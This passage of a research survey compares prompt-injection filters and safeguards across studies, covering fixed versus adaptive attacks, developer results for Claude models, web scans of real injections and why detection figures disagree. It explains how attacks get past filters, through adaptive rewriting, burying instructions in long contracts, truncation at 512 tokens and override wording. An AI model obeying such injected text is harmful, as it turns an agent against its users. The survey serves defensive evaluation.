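| Security rules before and after the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | not in 500 rounds |

The output filter was ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt. It had no recorded leaks in three further runs of 5,000 attacks each. A system that combined all the defenses also had no recorded leaks, but without the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something.

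Those 23 leaks were minor. The worst scored 0.10, and each complete credential adds 0.30 to the score, so none contained a complete credential. The remaining layers therefore kept the credentials secret in that run, even though each had failed when tested alone. In the combined system, the output filter's recorded benefit was stopping small leaks, such as the chatbot's assigned name or a phrase from its instructions.

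The output filter's perfect score is also partly due to how the researchers measured leaks. Both the filter and the scoring program look for exact text, so a reworded or encoded secret would get past the filter and not be counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The result is good evidence that the filter stops exact copies, but the number of other leaks is unknown.

An exact-text check works because the operator knows the secrets in advance. It would not stop an agent from following instructions on a web page to make an unauthorized payment or recommend a product, since neither action has to involve a secret. Deep and colleagues also don't report how often their filter blocked harmless replies. That rate matters because a chatbot may have good reason to repeat ordinary wording from its system prompt.

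### Developers' results with and without safeguards

Anthropic has published browser-agent results that separate the model's resistance from the effect of added safeguards. The attacker could adapt its attacks and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The ASR is the share of individual attacks that succeeded:

| Model | No safeguards | Earlier safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
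| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The models resisted most attacks without safeguards. Out of 1,000 attacks on Sonnet 4.5, about 862 would fail against the model alone, the improved safeguards would stop another 119, and 19 would succeed. These numbers are approximate because the attacker may have used different attacks against each configuration. The improved safeguards stopped 80% to 86% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while the earlier ones stopped 5% to 22%. The improved safeguards also mattered more than the choice of model, since Sonnet 4.5 with them had a much lower attack success rate than Opus 4.5 without any.

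The comparison evaluates the safeguards together, so it doesn't show how much a filter contributed. It also covers only attack success, not false alarms.

Attack success against a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, varied widely by task. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, the model's February 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) reports that, without safeguards, the ASR was 0% over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. A filter could not have improved that result, though it could have raised false alarms. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

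The safeguards thus reduced the 200-attempt rate by 27%, compared with 80% to 86% in the browser tests. These results aren't directly comparable, because a success rate that accumulates over many attempts can understate a filter's effect on each attempt. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, and a filter halves it. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success falls from 87% to 63%, also a reduction of about 27%. Real attempts are not independent, so this example doesn't establish the true effect of Anthropic's safeguards.

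Filters have fewer attacks left to stop with more recent models. The Decoder, another technology news site, reports that browser attacks on Claude Opus 5 had an ASR of 0% across 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the model will face, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3%. Only a test of the model without safeguards could show how much they contribute to such a result. In a broader injection test by the security company Gray Swan, the ASR after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

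Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 explains that the differences concern dangerous work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, not prompt injection, so comparing the two models doesn't show how much an injection filter helps. In Gray Swan's test of version 5, Mythos had an attack success rate of 2.6% and Fable 2.8%, so the difference in safeguards had little effect on injections. The version 5.1 system card describes Mythos 5.1 as Anthropic's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection.

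Outside testers may be unable to tell what stopped an attack. Reco, a security company, gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 nearly identical safety scores, but Fable returned an empty reply 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus, which usually explained why it was declining. Reco treats the empty replies as Fable's own defense, but they could come from a classifier outside the model. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers are one possible source, since the company acknowledges that they block some harmless requests and did so more often when Fable 5 was released.

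## Fixed attack tests and tests in which the attacker adapts

Most published results for filters come from fixed tests, in which the tester prepares the attacks beforehand and doesn't change them in response to the defense. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the defended system responds and revises the attacks. PIGuard stopped every attack in one fixed test but let 28% succeed when the attacker could adapt.

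### What each test estimates

A fixed test estimates how often a known set of attacks will succeed. The result applies to future attacks only if they resemble that set. Shire and Kim state this limit for PIDS-Bench, where the attacker uses six types of injection and gets no feedback from the detector.

The worst case is the success rate of the best attacks anyone could write. Let s(x, c) be 1 if the injected text x succeeds in case c (a user's request combined with an attacker's goal) and 0 if it fails. Then

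fixed-test ASR = average over all cases of s(prepared text, c)

worst-case ASR = average over all cases of the highest s(x, c) that any text x achieves

Nobody can try every possible text, so an adaptive test gives only a lower bound on how well the worst-case attack would do. A successful attack proves that the defense has a weakness, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker searched badly. Dhouib and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried an automated adaptive attack. Against most combinations of model and defense, no attempt scored above zero, so the attack program had no better-scoring attempt to build on. They don't count this as evidence of robustness and limit their claims for RAISED to fixed attacks.

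Three conditions largely determine an adaptive result:

- **What the attacker sees.** This can range from every internal value of the model and filter to a simple count of successful attacks.
- **How many attempts the attacker gets.** Some tests allow a few rounds of revision, while others set no limit on attempts or computing power.
- **Whether one text must work for many users.** Someone who plants text on a public page usually doesn't know what each visitor will ask an agent to do. An attacker who knows the request can tailor the text to it.

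### How narrow tests overstate a defense

Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, argue that developers have overstated both how well their defenses work and how little they interfere with ordinary use. They retested several defenses on the seven language tasks of Open-Prompt-Injection and on MMLU-PI, a set they made from multiple-choice exam questions. Two of the defenses were filters:

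| Filter and test set | AUC | Clean texts flagged | Fixed attacks missed | Adaptive attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1, Open-Prompt-Injection | 0.92 | 89% | 0% | not tested |
| Prompt Guard 1, MMLU-PI | 0.75 | 84% | 0% | not tested |
| Attention Tracker, Open-Prompt-Injection | 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 66–96% |
| Attention Tracker, MMLU-PI | 1.00 | 0% | 69% | 100% |

Attention Tracker missed 69% of the fixed attacks on MMLU-PI despite an AUC of 1.00, because its threshold was wrong for that dataset. An operator could correct the threshold with a few labelled examples.

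The failure against adaptive attacks is harder to fix. The attacker had full access to the small open model that Attention Tracker monitors, and could calculate the filter's score for each attempt. On Open-Prompt-Injection, the filter missed 66% of attacks under the tightest limit on what the attacker could change, and 96% under a looser limit. Every text that got past the filter also made the model do what the attacker wanted. The tests used only 50 cases on Open-Prompt-Injection and 25 on MMLU-PI, but the effect is far too large to be chance. An attacker who didn't know which model the filter used would probably do worse.

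Jia and colleagues conclude that detectors such as Prompt Guard and Attention Tracker are largely ineffective against adaptive attacks, but they ran the adaptive attack only on Attention Tracker. They also didn't retest DataSentinel, although all five of its creators worked on the study.

Jia and colleagues' evidence on utility comes from StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that train the main model to ignore injected instructions. The developers had compared the trained and untrained models with an older OpenAI model, and found that the trained models beat it about as often as the untrained ones did. Jia and colleagues compared trained and untrained versions of Llama 3 8B directly. An AI judge preferred the StruQ version's answers to the untrained version's only 21.6% of the time, and the SecAlign version's only 36.4%. On MMLU-PI, the model's score fell from 0.45 to 0.35 with StruQ and 0.34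 with SecAlign. For a filter, the corresponding measure of lost utility is the false positive rate.

Some defenses failed against attacks that weren't adapted to them. OpenAI trained GPT-4o-mini to prioritize instructions from more trusted sources, but a known handwritten attack still scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the two test sets, where 1 is complete success. Tailoring an attack to a defense doesn't always make it stronger. Against SecAlign on Open-Prompt-Injection, the same handwritten attack scored 0.06 before tailoring and 0.04 afterwards. A wider range of fixed attacks would have exposed some of the overstated claims, and a weak adaptive test can also miss problems.

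### AutoDojo's results

*AutoDojo* adds an adaptive attacker to AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks and to all of AgentDyn's tasks. The attacker isn't told which defense is running, only how many times each injected text succeeded. It has six rounds to revise its texts, and each text has to work across the different user requests that lead an agent to read it.

With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attack success rates for three filters were:

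| Filter | AgentDojo, fixed → adaptive | AgentDyn, fixed → adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% → 28.0% | 6.6% → 14.8% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% → 15.4% | 8.2% → 19.1% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% → 33.4% | 21.4% → 36.6% |

PIGuard does much better than ProtectAI in the fixed test on AgentDojo, but worse in the adaptive test. An operator who relies on a fixed test can therefore choose the wrong filter, as well as misjudge how much protection to expect.

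PIGuard's results also varied widely with the agent model. This table shows the ASR on AgentDojo without the filter, then with it:

| Agent model | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% → 0.0% | 52.4% → 28.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% → 0.0% | 34.7% → 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 22.6% → 0.0% | 16.5% → 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.9% → 0.0% | 8.7% → 5.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% → 0.0% | 1.8% → 0.8% |

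PIGuard still lowered the adaptive attacker's success rate by 36% to 87%, depending on the agent. But when no attack was present, it also reduced the share of tasks the agents completed by 23 to 44 percentage points.

When there was no filter, the adaptive attacks did worse than the fixed ones against three of the agents, because AutoDojo counts only newly written texts, even if an older one worked better. A real attacker could use the older text, so the adaptive figures can understate what an attacker could achieve.

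The results come from single runs, but a second test of PIGuard produced similar figures. *ROPE* (2026), which shares several researchers with AutoDojo, reports attack success rates of 26.7% with GPT-4o-mini, 4.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 33.0% with Qwen3-235B.

The risk also depends on how much the user leaves to the agent. With GPT-4o-mini and PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the whole task, such as changing an address to one given in the request. The rate was 54.2% when the agent's actions depended on outside content, as in a request to do everything on an online to-do list. An operator could therefore get more protection from the same filter by restricting the agent to precise requests.

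### Why adaptive tests disagree

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, reached attack success rates above 90% against three filters and 71% against PIGuard. Both rates are far above AutoDojo's 28%, but the two tests differed in what the attacker could do and how results were scored.

AutoDojo measures how well one attack text works across many requests, using a small budget and an attacker that sees only a count of successes. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defense could fail at all, so they chose the attack they thought most likely to defeat it and set no practical limit on computing power. According to AutoDojo, these attacks also drew on advice from human experts, the filter's internal scores and the agent's reasoning. Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures aren't necessarily comparable between defenses, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove that it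 is stronger than the other three filters.

AutoDojo also varied the attack conditions, again with PIGuard and GPT-4o-mini. Cutting the number of rounds from six to two lowered the ASR from 28.0% to 26.0%, and allowing twelve raised it to 30.8%. Letting the attacker tailor each text to one user request raised the ASR most on travel tasks, from 8.6% to 15.7%.

Giving the attacker the filter's scores and the reason for each failure lowered the overall ASR to 23.4%. The attacker concentrated on getting past the filter, and its texts became less effective at influencing the agent. A more skilled attacker might use the same information better. None of these changes brought the ASR close to 71%, so much greater computing power and human skill may explain most of the gap, but neither study isolates their effects.

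The attack method matters even when the number of attempts is the same. The best of four earlier adaptive methods had a success rate of 18.1% against PIGuard when given as many attempts as AutoDojo, which succeeded considerably more often. A developer who tested only the earlier methods would therefore have overestimated the filter's safety.

The choice of cases can also make adaptation look more powerful than it is. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that several defenses, including PIGuard, had a low ASR on fixed attacks but an ASR of up to 50.0% on adaptive ones. But the fixed test used 420 cases, while the adaptive test used 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable. Some of the increase could come from that selection. A fair comparison would run both kinds of attack on the same cases.

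Even so, the general pattern doesn't depend on one study's choices. *PIArena* (2026), which introduces a platform for testing injection defenses, also found that adaptive attacks succeeded significantly more often than fixed ones against nearly all the defenses it tested.

### When each kind of test is useful

A security boundary is a control that an operator trusts to stop attackers however hard they try. An agent that can move money might need one between the web pages it reads and its access to a bank account. A high ASR on a fixed test is enough to rule a filter out for that role, because an attacker can reuse the same texts, but only worst-case testing can show that a filter is strong enough. By this standard, the adaptive results rule out PIGuard as the only protection for such an agent.

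AutoDojo recommends training filters on the texts that an adaptive attack produces, so that the filters recognize more varied attacks. It also points out that the attacker can then run the same process against the improved filter. Testing the improved filter on the old texts is therefore another fixed test.

A filter that fails against an expert in a worst-case test can still reduce the number of incidents by stopping copied or careless attacks, because many attackers won't spend much effort on one target. In Ramakrishnan and Balaji's fixed test, the filter caught obvious attempts more reliably than sophisticated ones. Most of the attacks that got past all three of their layers belonged to the most advanced category.

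The value of a fixed test depends on what attackers are doing. A fixed test made from recent real attacks could estimate a filter's everyday benefit better than an adaptive test that assumes an expert attacker, but its results would need regular updating as attackers changed their methods.

### Evidence from the web

Large scans of the web suggest that most injections there are simple. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and added results from two services that scan internet-connected servers. It confirmed about 15,300 injections, 95% of which came from 54 templates. Many came from website owners who wanted to protect their content or identify AI visitors, rather than from criminals.

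These injections rarely worked, so a filter would have had few successful attacks to prevent. In 5,200 trials, 13 models followed them at most 8% of the time when the models received a page as plain text, and 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when the page kept its structure.

Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 known phrases and variations, then checked the matches by hand. This method probably makes real attacks look simpler than they are, because it misses injections with unfamiliar wording, which are also the ones a filter is most likely to miss. The collection therefore can't show what share of all real injections a filter would catch.

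Google searched an archive of public web pages for known prompt injection phrases, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to check the matches. It found no significant number of sophisticated attacks. However, the archive left out most social media, and malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Both scans also show how easily a filter could raise false alarms on the web. Google found that most of its initial matches were harmless, often because a page was discussing prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 pages in the main archive they searched, or about eight per million addresses. At that rate, a filter with a 1% FPR would raise over 1,000 false alarms for every real injection, even if it caught every injection. Agents don't visit pages at random, so the ratio in practice could be very different.

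OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that filters which classify incoming text don't usually catch fully developed attacks. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked against ChatGPT half the time in testing. OpenAI also says that most of the attempts it knows of to steal information through ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. It doesn't publish the number of attempts or a filter's detection rate, so outsiders can't check how often filters miss attacks or how often the model refuses.

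Attackers may also be becoming more organized. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint thought that templates shared between websites were a sign of organized tools. By July 2026, the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. These tools could give unskilled attackers some of the abilities that adaptive tests assume, which would make fixed tests based on older web injections a poorer guide to everyday risk.

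## Three widely tested filters compared across studies

ProtectAI v2, Prompt Guard 1 and Prompt Guard 2 appear in many published comparisons. All three can be downloaded and don't change between tests. On its developer page *prompt guard*, Meta recommends moving from version 1 to version 2, but researchers still test both.

Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested eleven filters on 683 private commercial contracts and 510 from CUAD, a public collection. They split each contract into pieces that fit the filter's input limit (512 tokens for the three compared here) and counted the contract as flagged if any piece scored above 0.5. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) tested both Prompt Guards on popular websites with malicious pop-ups added.

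The table leaves out test sets built to cause false alarms. Ranges cover the two contract collections or LongPIBench's eight sets of documents. For contracts, the AUC is paired, meaning the chance that a contract scores higher with an attack added than without it. Some studies omit the FPR but report enough other figures to calculate it, and the table marks those results as approximate. For example, Protect AI reports a detection rate of 99.7%, a precision of 91.6% and an accuracy of 95.3%. These figures are consistent only if about half the prompts were attacks and the filter flagged about 9% of the non-attack prompts.

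| Filter | Study | Texts and length | Threshold | Detection rate | FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | Protect AI | 20,000 prompts | default | 99.7% | about 9% | – |
| ProtectAI v2 | Jacob and colleagues | chats and application inputs | set for a 1% FPR | 2.0% | 1% | 0.705 |
| ProtectAI v2 | Shire and Kim | single prompts | 0.5 | 85.8% | about 5% | 0.974 |
| ProtectAI v2 | Heimann and colleagues | contracts in 512-token pieces | 0.5 | – | 43–61% | – |
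| ProtectAI v2 | Heimann and colleagues | contracts in 512-token pieces | set for a 1% FPR | 0–2.0% | 1% | 0.37–0.52 (paired) |
| ProtectAI, probably v2 | Liu and colleagues | documents of thousands of tokens | – | 0% | 0% | – |
| Prompt Guard 1 | Meta | documents, some with indirect injections | default | 71.4% | 1.0% | 0.966 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | Meta, later test | direct jailbreaks | set for a 1% FPR | 21.2% | 1% | 0.987 |
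| Prompt Guard 1 | Jacob and colleagues | chats and application inputs | 0.5 | 22.8% | 2.9% | 0.874 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | Jacob and colleagues | chats and application inputs | 0.99988 | 12.8% | 1.0% | 0.874 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | *WebAgentGuard* | web pages with pop-ups | – | 33.1% | about 33% | – |
| Prompt Guard 1 | Heimann and colleagues | contracts in 512-token pieces | 0.5 | – | 6–17% | – |
| Prompt Guard 1 | Heimann and colleagues | contracts in 512-token pieces | set for a 1% FPR | 3–24% | 1% | 0.65–0.70 (paired) |
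| Prompt Guard 1 | Liu and colleagues | documents of thousands of tokens | – | 0–67% | 0–4% | – |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Meta | direct jailbreaks | set for a 1% FPR | 97.5% | 1% | 0.998 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Shire and Kim | single prompts | 0.5 | 36.9% | 0.2% or less | – |
| Prompt Guard 2 | *Defusing Explosive Prompts* | texts cut at 256 tokens | default | 13.6% | 0.08% | 0.931 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | *WebAgentGuard* | web pages with pop-ups | – | 2.1% | about 2% | – |
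| Prompt Guard 2 | Heimann and colleagues | contracts in 512-token pieces | 0.5 | – | 0.2–1.0% | – |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Heimann and colleagues | contracts in 512-token pieces | set for a 1% FPR | 21–24% | 1% | 0.66–0.73 (paired) |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Liu and colleagues | documents of thousands of tokens | – | 95–100% | 41–100% | – |

### ProtectAI v2

Jacob and colleagues report an AUC of 0.705 for ProtectAI v2, while Shire and Kim report 0.974. Both teams name the same download, so the gap must come from the texts they used or the form in which the filter received them.

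The two studies' results may well differ because their inputs took different forms. Jacob and colleagues included a developer's prompt in every application input, even the harmless ones, and Protect AI's filter tends to raise false alarms on developers' prompts. Shire and Kim used single prompts of the kind a user would type. Neither study ran the filter both with and without the developer's prompt, so the size of this effect is unknown.

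Training overlap may have helped the filter in Shire and Kim's test. Protect AI lists the public collection chatbot_instruction_prompts among its training data. Of the 16,637 harmless texts in PIDS-Bench's main corpus, 4,961 came from "ChatBot Instructions", which appears to be the same collection, although GPT-4o-mini reworded every text. Jacob and colleagues found no overlap between their test data and the filter's training data, but they could check only what Protect AI had disclosed. When a developer posting as timesler asked for more information in *Details of training dataset(s)*, the company answered that it balances transparency with confidentiality.

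The attacks differ as well. Some of Jacob and colleagues' attacks only add a second task to ordinary data, while the largest group in PIDS-Bench, 29% of the attacks, explicitly tells the model to drop its earlier instructions. To measure the effect of such wording, Heimann and colleagues wrote 504 sentences, varying one feature at a time. Adding an explicit override raised ProtectAI v2's average score from 0.54 to 1.00.

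A stock legal opening had almost exactly the same effect on the score. The filter wrongly flagged 43% to 61% of contracts, and many of these false alarms probably occurred because contracts routinely use such openings. The legal opening hardly changed the score from the older ProtectAI v1, which flagged only 0.6% to 2.4% of contracts. However, v1 wasn't a better detector, since its paired AUC was about 0.5, no better than chance.

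Surrounding text can also hide an attack from ProtectAI v2. The filter flagged all four of Heimann and colleagues' chatbot-style attacks when it read them alone, but it caught them only 9% of the time inside contracts that it had not already flagged. Every piece fit within the filter's 512-token limit, so truncation wasn't the cause. This is direct evidence for dilution, but it comes from only 11 of the 60 contracts in the test, because the filter had already flagged the other 49.

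Protect AI reported a detection rate of 99.7% for its filter, while Shire and Kim measured 85.8%. A difference in false positives explains part of this gap, because the filter flagged about twice as large a share of harmless prompts in Protect AI's test as in Shire and Kim's. When Shire and Kim lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.002, detection rose to 91.3% and the implied false positive rate rose to about 6%. The remaining difference could come from the test prompts, which Protect AI took from three datasets it had excluded from training.

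### The DeBERTa detector in LongPIBench

Liu and colleagues tested a filter they call only "Deberta". On all eight sets, it missed every attack and flagged no clean documents. The filter was probably ProtectAI v2, because their reference for it has the same title and year (2024) as the citation Protect AI recommends for v2. Jacob and colleagues cite v1 under a slightly different title, dated 2023. The citation doesn't prove which model Liu and colleagues tested, however.

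This result differs sharply from v2's behavior on contracts, where it flagged about half of the clean documents. Truncation could explain the difference. Protect AI's sample code discards everything after the first 512 tokens, and the attacks in LongPIBench's main tests were probably at the end of each document. Liu and colleagues don't say so directly, but their main attack success rates on Llama 3.1 8B match the rates for attacks at the end in all four tasks. A filter that received only the first 512 tokens would miss all of those attacks, and might not flag the opening of a paper or résumé.

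Both Prompt Guards have the same 512-token limit, yet each caught attacks in the same documents. The limit could therefore explain ProtectAI v2's misses only if the testers split the text for Meta's filters but not for Protect AI's. That is possible, because Meta supplies a tool for splitting long inputs, whereas Protect AI announced models for long documents only for its commercial partners. Until someone reruns the test with a named version and a stated splitting method, the 100% miss rate shouldn't count as a measurement of how well ProtectAI v2 recognizes attacks.

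### Prompt Guard 1

Meta's detection rate of 71% and Jacob and colleagues' 12.8% are both at a 1% FPR, so a difference in false positive rate doesn't explain the gap. However, the two studies counted different labels. Meta counted a text as detected if the filter labelled it as either an injection or a jailbreak. PromptShield's main text and appendix disagree about which label it used, but the appendix is more specific, so 12.8% is most likely the result for the jailbreak label alone. The researchers had found that the filter labelled even greetings such as "hello!" as injections.

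Counting both labels would probably not bring Jacob and colleagues' result up to 71%. In its sample code, Meta describes the combined score as the probability of "any embedded instructions (malicious or benign)". Flagging inputs by that score works well on Meta's test set, where the harmless texts are documents with no injected instructions. Jacob and colleagues' harmless application inputs all include a developer's instructions, so the same method could flag a large share of them. Keeping the FPR at 1% would then require a higher threshold, which would lower detection again.

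In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that this problem is widespread. In most earlier benchmarks, only the attacks contain instructions, so a filter can do well by flagging every instruction. Their benchmark adds instructions that help with the user's task, such as a grammar tool's advice to use the active voice. The paper lists a Meta filter among those that typically treat any instruction as malicious. This description fits Prompt Guard 1's injection label but not Prompt Guard 2's narrower definition of an attack.

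Prompt Guard 1's results also depend heavily on the exact false positive rate (FPR), because many harmless texts score close to 1. Jacob and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.999 and still had an FPR of 1.8%. They needed a threshold of 0.99988 to reach 1%. Meta's own tests show the same sensitivity. On one set of unfamiliar jailbreaks, the filter detected 97.5% at a 3.9% FPR. In the later test on a different private set, it detected 21.2% at a 1% FPR, despite an AUC of 0.987. Meta's own results at a 1% FPR are 50 percentage points apart, so the gap between 71% and 13% is not simply a dispute between Meta and outside researchers.

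Text length also matters. Heimann and colleagues tested this directly by giving the filters increasingly long extracts from 300 starting points in clean contracts. Prompt Guard 1's flag rate fell by 37 percentage points as the extracts grew from 64 to 96 tokens. This may help explain why the filter flagged 84% to 89% of the mostly short clean texts in the 2025 study by Jia, Shao and colleagues but only 6% to 17% of contracts. The choice of label could also have contributed to the difference.

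On web pages with pop-ups, Prompt Guard 1 flagged about a third of the attacked pages and about a third of the harmless ones, as random flagging would. The choice of label or threshold need not explain much of this result.

### Prompt Guard 2

Prompt Guard 2's low detection rates come partly from a strict default threshold. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* reports that the filter caught only 13.6% of attacks but had an AUC of 0.931, and attributes the low rate to a poorly chosen threshold rather than an inability to recognize attacks. The FPR of 0.08% supports this, because an operator who can accept 1% could lower the threshold considerably. In PIDS-Bench, the filter's F1 of 0.539 and detection rate of 36.9% also imply an FPR of 0.2% or less on ordinary prompts. The filter produces a probability, but Shire and Kim treated its output as a yes-or-no answer and calculated no AUC, which would have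 shown how much of the shortfall a lower threshold might recover.

Lowering the threshold does not always improve detection enough. At a 1% false positive rate on contracts, Prompt Guard 2 detected 21% to 24% of the attacks, about the same as the 22% caught by a list of five keyword patterns. The attacks were detectable, since Claude Opus 4.8, used as a judge, had a paired AUC of 1.000 and flagged no clean contracts.

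The type of attack explains more. In Heimann and colleagues' controlled sentences, adding an explicit override raised Prompt Guard 2's average score from 0.04 to 0.94. Without an override, most instructions scored very low, whether harmful or not. This fits Meta's definition of an attack, but most benchmarks also count many other inputs as attacks. Only 29% of the attacks in PIDS-Bench are direct overrides, and the rest include role-play, false context and attempts to extract data.

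Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2* shows how much the filter's score can depend on the test collection, even with the same software and the default threshold. The filter caught 97.3% of the attacks in Gandalf, a collection from a password-guessing game, but its F1 on deepset's collection was only 0.235. It would get exactly that score by catching 8 of the 60 injections in the test portion with no false alarms. The page also gives an FPR of 3.2% on NotInject, which isn't possible for the full set of 339 texts, so Mozilla.ai must have used a subset.

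LongPIBench's results are the hardest to reconcile with the others, because Prompt Guard 2 flagged 41% to 100% of its clean documents but 1% or less of contracts. Both studies used long working documents, so length alone can't explain the difference. Heimann and colleagues kept every piece of text within the filter's 512-token limit, while Liu and colleagues appear to have processed whole documents at once in their main test. Text far beyond the limit might make the scores unreliable. A different threshold could also contribute, as could some feature of papers, résumés, emails and code that contracts lack.

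Another possibility is that LongPIBench's results for the two Prompt Guards are swapped. On contracts, web pages and NotInject, version 1 flagged far more harmless text than version 2, but LongPIBench reports the opposite. All four of its creators also worked on the 2025 study in which version 1 flagged most clean texts and missed no fixed attacks, which is close to what they now report for version 2. Their new figures for version 1, with few false alarms and many missed attacks, resemble version 2's results elsewhere. LongPIBench's attack mainly claims authority, which version 2 isn't designed to catch unless the text also tries to override earlier instructions. The study contains no evidence of a mix-up, and its discussion matches its tables. Rerunning both filters on a few of the documents would settle the question.

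### Which scores are comparable

Several pairs in the table look comparable but aren't:

- Meta's 97.5% for Prompt Guard 2 and LongPIBench's 95–100% are for different tasks at very different false positive rates. In LongPIBench, the filter also flagged most of the harmless documents in most sets.
- The FPR on contracts is for whole documents, and each has many pieces that could trigger a false alarm. The FPR in PIDS-Bench is for single prompts.
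- A paired AUC removes differences between contracts by comparing each one with itself. An ordinary AUC compares every attack with every harmless text, so 0.73 on contracts isn't necessarily better than 0.705 in PromptShield.
- Meta's 71.4% and Jacob and colleagues' 12.8% for Prompt Guard 1 have the same FPR but use different labels and different kinds of harmless text.

Comparisons within one study are safer because the filters process the same texts, but even these don't produce a stable ranking. At the default threshold in PIDS-Bench, ProtectAI v2 caught more than twice as many attacks as Prompt Guard 2. On contracts, Prompt Guard 2 caught at least ten times as many as ProtectAI v2 at a 1% false positive rate. The ranking on false alarms also changes within PIDS-Bench's difficult harmless texts. ProtectAI v2 flagged 8.3% of those from public collections and Prompt Guard 2 flagged 10.2%,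 but on the specially written texts ProtectAI v2 flagged 41.0% and Prompt Guard 2 flagged 22.3%.

A controlled comparison would use one exact version of each filter and one rule for counting labels. It would also fix whether the input includes the developer's prompt, how the software splits long texts, and the false positive rate. Testers would choose the threshold on separate harmless texts from the same source. They could then change one of these conditions at a time. Akinrele and Gowda used part of this design when they ran an unmodified ProtectAI v2 on several datasets with the same measures and threshold procedure.

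To find out why ProtectAI v2's two AUCs differ, testers could first use existing data to score PromptShield's attacks against PIDS-Bench's harmless texts, and PIDS-Bench's attacks against PromptShield's harmless texts. If the AUC is high whenever the harmless texts come from PIDS-Bench, those texts account for most of the gap, and the same reasoning applies to the attacks. Rerunning PromptShield without the developers' prompts would then show how much of the difference comes from the texts themselves and how much from how the testers presented them.
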